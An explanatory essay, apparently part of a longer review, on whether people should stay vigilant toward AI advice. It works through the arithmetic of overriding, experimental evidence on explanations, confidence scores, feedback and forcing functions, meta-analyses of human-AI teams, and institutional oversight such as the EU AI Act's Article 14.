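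Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the AI. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. The teams again erred in both directions, with 73% of decisions coming too late, after the AI may already have lost the team points, and 18% too early. No team could have timed every decision perfectly without knowing the questions in advance.

### When overriding pays

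The quiz players benefited from second-guessing AIs that were often wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same behavior could make results worse. Four quantities determine whether it does:

- a is the probability that the AI is right.
- f is the share of right advice that the user overrides.
- d is the share of wrong advice that the user overrides.
- r is the probability that the user's own answer is right after she overrides wrong advice.

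The user gets a right answer either by following right advice or by replacing wrong advice with a right answer. Her accuracy is therefore

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

If she always followed the AI, her accuracy would be a. Overriding gains her (1 − a)dr and loses her af, so it beats always following only if

dr / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side measures how well she picks out and corrects errors. The right side is the odds that the AI is right, which rise steeply as it improves. The odds are 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%.

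Suppose a user overrides 10% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The left side is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. For every 100 questions:

| AI's accuracy | Right answers she loses | Wrong answers she corrects | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 83.3% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.3% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.5 | 89.6% |

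Her checking improves accuracy with the 75% AI but makes it much worse with the 95% AI, although her skill is the same in both cases. The better AI leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. To improve on the 95% AI while still catching half its errors, she would have to override less than 2.6% of its right answers.

Noticing an error is also less useful if the user cannot correct it. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so r is 1. On an open question, she may replace one wrong answer with another. If she finds the right answer only 40% of the time, the left side falls from 5 to 2, and her checking lowers accuracy from the AI's 75% to 72.5%.

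The table holds her behavior constant as the AI improves. In practice, she might learn to override it less. But a better AI might make fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones could be harder to catch.

*Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which letting people adjust a prediction lowered accuracy. Participants could use a prediction from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate. When they had to accept the prediction unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, despite the lower accuracy. Some of the adjustable forecasts that Dietvorst and colleagues tested also made people more willing to use an algorithm but worse at benefiting from it.

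### Stakes, costs and where to look

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a missed tumor is much worse than an unnecessary test. Let G be the benefit of correcting wrong advice and L the harm of overriding right advice. Overriding then pays if

dr / f > (a / (1 − a)) × (L / G)

Suppose software labels 1,000 scans "no tumor" and is right about 990 of them. A radiologist who overrides 10% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones sends 99 healthy patients for further tests and finds five of the ten missed tumors. Her accuracy is 89.6%, far below the software's 99%. But the overrides are worthwhile if finding one tumor justifies about 20 unnecessary tests, which it may well do. If the software had labeled the scans "tumor", she would need a much stronger reason to override it, because that would mean sending patients home.

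Checking also takes time, whether or not it leads to an override. If c is the cost of checking one answer, checking pays only if

(1 − a)drG − afL > c

In the example with the 75% AI, checking produces five more right answers per 100 questions. If each check takes three minutes, the user spends five hours checking, or one hour per extra right answer. That might be worthwhile for diagnoses but not for film recommendations. At the same speed, the radiologist would spend 50 hours checking the 1,000 scans to find five tumors, on top of the cost of the unnecessary tests.

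A user can often do better by checking only some of the advice. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 scans, with 99% accuracy on the 80 easy ones and 79% on the 20 hard ones. With the same override rates as before, a radiologist who checks every scan is right on 88% of them. If she follows the AI on the easy scans and checks only the hard ones, she is right on about 95.5%, slightly more than the AI, and does a fifth of the checking. But she has to know which scans are hard for the AI, and these may not be the ones that are hard for her. The quiz teams tried something similar when they muted AIs more often on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

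She also has to know roughly how accurate the AI is. Checking is one way to find out, but it takes more than a few checks. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, so 20 checks that find no errors do not show that she should use the 95% row of the table. Early checks can be worth more than the errors they catch because they also help her decide how much to check later.

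### How good were the overrides in the chatbot experiments?

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Even if they had always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, the left side of the condition would be

0.202 / 0.073 = 2.8

Overriding at these rates beats always following the chatbot only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. Across the three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one about three-quarters of the time. If that was also true in Study 1, the limit falls to about 67%.

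Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, participants did better by overriding some of its answers than they would have by copying them all. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, the same override rates would have given an accuracy of at most 85%, compared with 90% for copying every answer.

This compares two ways of using the chatbot's answers, not results with and without a chatbot. By the earlier calculation of the value of access, a person using a 90% accurate chatbot could do much better than she would alone and still lose accuracy by overriding it too often.

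Study 3 shows that overriding a more reliable chatbot can still improve accuracy if people are better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who received neither payment nor feedback overrode at rates that would improve accuracy only if the chatbot was right less than about 62% of the time. For participants who received both, the limit was about 84%. Both figures again assume that people always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

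The limits apply only to these override rates, and people might behave differently with a chatbot that was usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice, by a rough calculation from the reported totals. At their override rates, overriding would have helped only if the advice had been correct less than about 60% of the time, but it was correct 75% of the time.

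## Whether vigilance can be produced and sustained

People could improve results by overriding an accurate AI if they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zerilli and colleagues think system design can help. They consider transparency important for vigilance but doubt that explaining how an algorithm reached its answer is the best form of transparency. They suggest that information about the AI's confidence and past performance may work better, as may dynamic task allocation, in which work moves between person and machine as circumstances change.

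To test such a method, researchers can add the share of right advice that people follow to the share of wrong advice that they override, as with Doctor D's two rates. The sum rises if the method helps people tell right advice from wrong, but stays about the same if it only makes them more willing to agree.

A better score may not mean that people have become more vigilant. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification.

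### Explanations

An explanation should help users by letting them find flaws in the AI's reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea and a related one in an experiment on used-car prices. Its 240 participants judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that had examined the car's photographs and its specifications, such as age and mileage. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw all of this, with an explanation for each verdict. The researchers expected people to treat a conflict between the separate verdicts as a warning to look harder.

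| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Sum of the two rates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 112% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 108% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 112% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 113% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions, which the experiment used to measure appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the AI was right about 75% of the cars, so people would have done better by always following it. The sum of the two rates barely changed, so the fullest display mostly made people agree with the AI more often. Agreeing more often helps only if the AI is accurate enough. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 30% of the time, the fullest display would lower their accuracy from 51% to 48%.

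When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

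Participants were never told which of their decisions were right, so the study does not show whether people could learn to use a conflict as a warning in cases where it does predict errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Following a marked route through a maze, for example, is quicker than finding one. A paragraph about a car's mileage saves much less effort when checking a price estimate, because the reader still has to know what such cars cost. In the criminal-justice experiment by Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues, people who saw only explanations were better at overriding wrong advice. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis that found explanations added no benefit over showing the AI's prediction alone.

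### Sources, inconsistencies and warnings

A link to a source also makes checking easier, and the evidence for sources is better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources improved discrimination by encouraging people to rely on right suggestions and discouraging them from accepting wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source reduces the effort of checking, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

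*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests using software to find and highlight these inconsistencies, but this would not help with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

General warnings have worked less well. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tended to fail were more useful, and helped people detect errors in three domains. A radiologist who knows that her software often mistakes old scars for tumors has a specific error to look for, which she would not learn from a general reminder that software is fallible.

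### Three methods compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of presenting advice from the language model GPT-4o against ordinary advice. Its 400 participants answered two hard questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They then saw the model's advice, which the researchers had made good or bad at random, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The second also saw a reminder to verify it, and the third saw the advice with red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

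All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some comparisons, but generally by making people follow the model less. On the law questions, the highlighting and the missing answer made people better at keeping their own answer when the advice was wrong. Both also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, although this could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and it did so on the law questions but not on the jars.

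None of the methods clearly improved people's final answers either. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the law questions right before seeing advice and 46.1% afterward. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than after they chose correctly.

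It is surprising that the reminder worked, because it was the same for good and bad advice and so gave no sign of which was which. It may have prompted people to read more carefully. But each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers warn that its effect may wear off through alert fatigue.

### Stated confidence

The highlighting in that experiment showed the model's confidence in each word. An AI can also attach a confidence percentage to its whole answer. The case for doing so depends on two properties of the percentage, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the AI is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. It is sensitive if the AI is more confident when right than when wrong.

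An AI can have calibration without sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 scans right. If it reports 80% confidence on all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist cannot use the figure to decide which scans to check. If it reports 70% on every scan it gets right and 60% on every scan it gets wrong, it is badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out all its mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) concludes that a confidence score with no sensitivity is uninformative. Such a score could still show the radiologist how accurate the AI is overall.

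Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that metacognitive sensitivity will probably be critical for calibrating trust and using AI advice well. They note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if its answers are poor. Expressing confidence can therefore do harm unless the AI expresses less of it when its answers are wrong.

A less extreme example shows how much a sensitive score could help. Suppose the AI is sure about 60 of the 100 scans and gets 57 of them right, and is unsure about the other 40 and gets 23 right. The radiologist reads 70% of scans correctly, including 70% of those that the AI finds hard. If she follows the AI where it is sure and herself where it is not, she gets

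57 + 0.7 × 40 = 85

scans right, compared with 80 for the AI and 70 for her alone. She doesn't have to spot any errors herself, because the AI's confidence tells her when to rely on her own reading. But this rule cannot catch the three mistakes the AI makes when it is sure.

Lee and colleagues offer an argument and a framework for testing it, but the experimental support is mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people worked with an automated aid that gave a valid confidence rating on each trial, reflecting how hard the problem was. The rating did not improve their performance. They already followed the aid less on harder problems, so they may have sensed much of the difficulty without the rating. Explaining some simple features of the aid's algorithm beforehand helped substantially. This fits the finding that people benefit from learning where a system tends to fail.

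### When the AI gives no advice

An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. In the example above, it would label only the 60 scans it was sure of and be right on 95% of them. The radiologist would have to read the other 40 without its help.

This works only if people still listen when the AI does give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received it on only some, and knew the AI was being selective. Selective advice made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they got, while people who did not tended to become less willing.

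The self-described experts who received constant advice accepted less of it over time, although the advice was never bad. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with their own. Selective advice reduced that effort and slowed the decline in acceptance. An exploratory analysis suggests that it also made these users' decisions more accurate.

The experiment shows how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice, but not whether abstention makes them better at catching errors, because the advice was always sound. The researchers also withheld advice at random, rather than where it would have been poor. Abstention may still reduce the need for vigilance, since an AI that withholds its weakest advice leaves fewer mistakes for users to find. It could also make users less careful with the advice that remains, which this experiment could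 not test.

### Performance records and feedback

People may rely too little on an AI even when they know how accurate it has been. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy a lot, but only to 49.8%, far below what they could have expected from copying it. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

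Each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This resembles the result with the math-score forecasts, where participants knew the model's average error but not their own. Users have difficulty applying a figure for the AI's accuracy when they don't know how accurate they are themselves.

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reports that in experiments by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people who gained experience with an automated aid tended to underuse it, even when it did better than they did. The underuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. The feedback worked even when they could not see the aid's individual decisions, so they must have learned how good it was overall rather than which decisions to doubt. Following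 the aid more was an improvement when it was better than they were.

Feedback on individual answers may also help people tell good advice from bad. It did so in the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, and in Shaw and Nave's third study, which combined it with payment for accuracy. The evidence for feedback is among the best for any method tested so far.

Feedback is also hard to provide in fields such as medicine and finance, where people often learn the outcome of a decision late or never, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out. An employer could instead have staff practice on old cases with known outcomes. However, staff who learn to recognize the errors in those cases may miss new kinds of error after the software changes.

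### Making people answer or wait first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. For example, a program might make users give their own answer before it shows the AI's, or make them wait for the advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions on decisions about nutrition. These functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking), who may need help least. Users also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found such functions frustrating or cumbersome, and warns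 that too much interruption can lower performance. Users may therefore abandon these designs before benefiting from them.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. The paper also describes research in which users saw only part of the AI's solution and had to complete it. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Making people work harder is not useful in itself, and a complete solution may be easier to check.

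Answering first also offers only limited protection against bad advice. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, including the group that saw ordinary advice, and they still accepted a lot of bad advice. An initial answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but they have to work out for themselves which is right. Answering first can also make under-reliance worse if people become attached to a wrong answer, as the confident quiz players did.

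### Moving work between person and machine

Dynamic task allocation changes who does what, while the other methods have the same person check every case in the same way. A hospital might let software clear the easiest scans, send the hardest ones to a radiologist without any label, and change the division of work when the software's error rate rises or she gets tired. She would check fewer scans, so she could give each one more attention.

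Another version gives people back a task that the machine normally does. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, participants handled several tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Those who had to take over the gauges briefly midway through were better afterward at noticing when the automation failed. This is direct evidence that people can recover their vigilance, but monitoring instruments for faults is simpler than judging whether a diagnosis is right.

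The benefits also depend on who decides when to switch. The quiz teams usually muted their AI partners too late. An automatic system could switch sooner if it had a reliable sign that the AI was about to do badly. That sign would have to be something like a sensitive confidence score, so task allocation would still depend on telling right answers from wrong.

Zerilli and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that explanations would be enough. Of the alternatives they preferred, performance feedback has worked in several experiments, confidence ratings have sometimes failed, and the evidence for task allocation comes from a different kind of research.

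### A friendly chatbot

Designers can also make vigilance harder without meaning to. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes said a mosquito. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically, near a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

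Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others received the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. Its friendliness was no indication of whether it was right, so the extra agreement did only harm. The two chatbots differed only modestly in perceived warmth, because people rated even the neutral one as fairly warm (4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one).

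Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. A vigilant user should decide case by case, but some people checked every answer, spending time on right ones, and others checked none, which left them with no protection from wrong ones.

People who checked the chatbot's answers with another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with confusing search results, so web search may work better on other questions. People also chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways. People more familiar with chatbots and AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

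### From minutes to months

Most of these results come from short online tasks with paid volunteers. Participants typically spent less than ten minutes on the task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 17 minutes on the used-car study and about 20 minutes on the study of warm and neutral chatbots. A method that keeps people alert for that long may not do so for a working day, let alone a year.

Attention is hard to maintain in long monitoring tasks. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed double steps more often after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Reading scans is more varied than watching a pointer, so the decline may be slower, but a radiologist who mostly confirms correct AI labels faces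 some of the same monotony.

Better AI makes the job more monotonous. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and the software is right on 99% of them, she will see one wrong label every two days. If it is right on 99.9%, she will see about one a month. Errors this rare are easy to miss, even for someone who searches as thoroughly as the circuit-board inspectors did. At one error a month, she would also need years to find out how good she is at catching them.

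A hospital could make errors less rare by adding old scans with deliberately wrong labels. With the 99% software, adding two a day would give the radiologist five times as many errors to find, but she would then see wrong labels on about 5% of scans instead of 1%. If she concluded that the software was wrong that often, she might override too much correct advice. Telling her about each planted error right after she dealt with it would help prevent this and give her the feedback that her job usually lacks. The hospital would still have to show that she caught more of the real errors, not only the planted ones.

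Evidence from real work suggests that constant checking can drive people away from AI advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues' study of radiologists who used AI tools in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's results with their own that they stopped taking the AI's results into account. They still made their own diagnoses, so they had not become careless, but the hospital gained nothing from the AI.

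Other people keep using AI while worrying about it. *When AI works, employees worry* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) surveyed 642 employees who worked at least partly from home and used AI for work at least once a week. Employees first reported how much they relied on AI to do tasks for them. Seven weeks later, they reported how much they thought about that work outside working hours, for example by wondering whether the AI had made mistakes. The paper calls this thinking "AI process vigilance".

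Employees who delegated more work to AI worried more about it (a correlation of 0.553, or about 31% of the variation in worry). Those who worried more also dwelt more on work in their free time and recovered from it less well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worry to accountability, since an employee who hands a report to an AI still has to answer for any wrong figures. The link between worrying about the AI's work and dwelling on work in general was not noticeably weaker among employees who preferred to keep work and private life separate.

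The survey cannot show that delegating to AI caused the worry, or that the worry made it harder for employees to recover after work. Employees reported their worry and their recovery at the same time, and an anxious or overworked person might worry more and recover less well regardless of the tools they used. The study's strength is that it covers people's actual jobs over several weeks.

It also describes a form of vigilance that may do no good. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the worried employees checked the AI's work more carefully or found more mistakes. An employee who approves a report without reading it, then wonders all evening whether it was right, does not make the report any more accurate by worrying. Checking its three most important figures before she leaves work would take a few minutes and might let her stop thinking about it.

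## Whether active skepticism is the right target

An employee who checks the three most important figures in an AI-written report is being vigilant in a small way. Her check is worthwhile if the AI sometimes gets such figures wrong and she can tell when it has. Otherwise vigilance may be the wrong aim, and she could instead trust the AI as much as its record justifies, follow it without question, or rely on others to test it and catch its errors.

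### Staying skeptical

The argument for vigilance has three premises:

1. AI systems make mistakes that nobody can fully predict.
2. The person who receives the advice is often the last one who could stop a mistake before it does harm.
3. She will notice the mistake only if she thinks critically about the advice.

If these are true, she should stay skeptical even of a system that is usually right.

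*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* offers some support for active skepticism as a target. It warns that in unfamiliar conditions AI can fail silently and with high confidence, and it says that teams do best when people actively question AI recommendations. It reports that in clinical settings, teams have outperformed both clinicians and AI on their own when the clinicians had learned to question the AI's output and the system gave evidence for its advice. Since those clinicians had training and evidence to examine, skepticism alone may not explain the teams' success.

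People also need relevant knowledge to judge advice well. Irlenbusch describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information and could use it to question the advice.

But thinking critically is often not enough. The circuit-board inspectors looked at nearly all of each image and still missed defects. Skeptical users also reject some correct advice, so skepticism does more harm than good once the AI is accurate enough. And people cannot stay skeptical indefinitely, because fatigue and heavy mental load reduce their vigilance.

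Defenders of vigilance can reply by asking for less of it. A radiologist, for example, could question the software only when she has information about the patient that the software lacks. Defenders can also point out that if nobody ever questions an AI, nobody will notice when it gets worse. When a hospital buys new scanners, someone needs to check whether the software still works on the new images. But that person doesn't have to be the radiologist or check every scan.

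### Matching trust to accuracy

People who favor calibration think the right amount of skepticism depends on the system. Someone equally suspicious of an AI that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time misjudges at least one of them. In his survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch concludes that the aim should be "warranted trust", which depends on what the system can do, where it fails and what safeguards surround it.

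The experiments he reviews include clear cases of both too little trust and too much. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often refused to hand hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. They delegated more after getting feedback on their own errors. Chevrier and colleagues found the opposite problem, which they call algorithmic credulity. Their participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a person, and they earned less as a result. Telling everyone to be more skeptical might have helped Chevrier's participants, but it would have made the managers' decisions worse.

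Calibration assumes that people can find out how accurate an AI is and will act on what they learn, but both are difficult. Irlenbusch cites a study in which investors had trouble distinguishing an algorithm's skill from its luck, which slowed their move to better-performing algorithms. The difficulty is partly mathematical. An algorithm with no skill and a 50% chance of beating the market in any given month still has about an 18% chance of beating it in at least 55 of 100 months, so more than eight years of results could leave an investor unsure. In another study he cites, by Diecidue and colleagues, people did not respond enough to differences in the probability that a machine's predictions were right.

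A hospital or an employer can do some of this work for its staff. Irlenbusch recommends giving users evidence of how the AI performs on their own task compared with realistic alternatives, including human judgment. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that performance feedback made participants rely on AI more but rarely removed their desire to stay in control. Irlenbusch thinks reluctance to give up control can be reasonable in people who have to answer for the outcome.

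Even perfect calibration would not tell a radiologist which scan to doubt.

### Following the AI, or leaving it the task

If the AI is more accurate than its user and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, her corrections will make the results worse. She should then follow its advice or leave the task to it entirely.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the problem with two imaginary hospitals that use a program called DocBot to plan treatment. One hospital applies its plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them first. Suppose DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 patients would divide up as follows:

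| | DocBot is right | DocBot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor is right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Doctor is wrong** | 18 | 2 |

Of the 26 cases where only one of them is right, DocBot is right in 18 and the doctor in eight. If she insisted on her own diagnosis in a random half of these cases, she would correct four of DocBot's mistakes and introduce nine of her own, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%. She can improve on DocBot only if she is good at recognizing the eight cases where she should insist.

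Experiments suggest that people in her position usually fail. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured how people, AI and human-AI teams performed on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then did the same for experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both report differences in standard deviations, much like the d in the studies of appreciation:

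| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people, but the average human-AI team does worse than its better member would have done alone. The result depends heavily on which member is better. In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

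One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its answer. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

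The potential gains were large even for the hotel reviews, but people could not tell whether they or the AI was right. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews.

The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of them come with a measurement of the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Some figures could be wrong, but the result closely matches the 2024 analysis, which the researchers did by hand.

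Two randomized trials led by Ethan Goh tested doctors with and without GPT-4, and also GPT-4 alone. In the 2024 trial with 50 physicians described earlier, access to the model barely improved their diagnoses, and the model alone scored much higher. In a 2025 trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The doctors did not clearly improve on the model's own performance in either trial.

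However, both trials used written cases in which somebody had already gathered the facts. A doctor who examines patients has to notice what is worth writing down. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors would probably add even less to the best current models on such written cases.

Irlenbusch describes similar evidence from a 2026 field experiment in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues, in which AI helped to screen teachers applying for jobs. Full automation worked better than giving AI advice to human evaluators, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

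#### Could better teamwork close the gap?

The averages do not prove that people should always defer. Comparing a team with "the better of the two" sets a demanding standard, because researchers learn which was better only after the experiment. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and a team that is just as good as either will appear to fall short.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

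Berger and colleagues found that feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (0.30), although that average comes from 24 effect sizes and could be due to chance. People may need to learn which explanations came with wrong answers before they can use explanations to spot mistakes. But none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

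In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Dividing the work between people and AI might be better, but only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average gain over the better of the two working alone (0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though this too is only a correlation.

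Results also depend on who divides the work. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI together outperformed the AI alone, but only when the AI selected which cases to pass to people. When people made the selection, they did badly because they could not tell which cases were hard for them. A hospital that follows this approach would still use its doctors' judgment, but only on the cases the software passed to them.

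Deference can also have harms that an experiment on individual users does not measure. In another study by Fügener and colleagues, working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments more alike. If doctors all copy the same program, they can't discover its mistakes by comparing notes, as doctors who disagree sometimes can. People may also defer for the wrong reasons. Feier and colleagues found that people who had delegated a task faced milder punishment for a bad result if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a person.

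Supporters of deference can accept these points and still deny that every user should second-guess every answer. But they must then accept that someone else needs to check whether the AI's advice is worth following.

### Putting the burden on institutions

The fourth view is that this responsibility belongs to the organizations that build, buy and regulate AI, because individual users are too unreliable to protect the public by themselves and many faults are visible only across a large number of cases.

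If a program's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would go from seeing one wrong label every two days to one a day, and she would not recognize all of them. A group of hospitals that compared 10,000 labels with the patients' later diagnoses would find about 200 errors instead of the expected 100, an increase that chance would almost never produce. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* uses the word "algorithmovigilance" for continuous monitoring of this kind after a system enters use. Unlike the vigilance of individual users, this monitoring is a task for institutions.

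Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made an influential case for this position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and compared these requirements with research on what people can do. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, summarizes Green's conclusion that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them, because they rely on algorithms both too much and too little and judge the accuracy of predictions badly.

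Green also argues that such policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to use and by letting the agency that chose it shift the blame to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. He would require agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit their case for public review.

In-Mind reports a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. Patients might therefore prefer the hospital where doctors review DocBot's plans, even if the review doesn't improve the plans. Their trust would then be a concern, because it would rest on an ineffective safeguard.

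#### Article 14

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or health care, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

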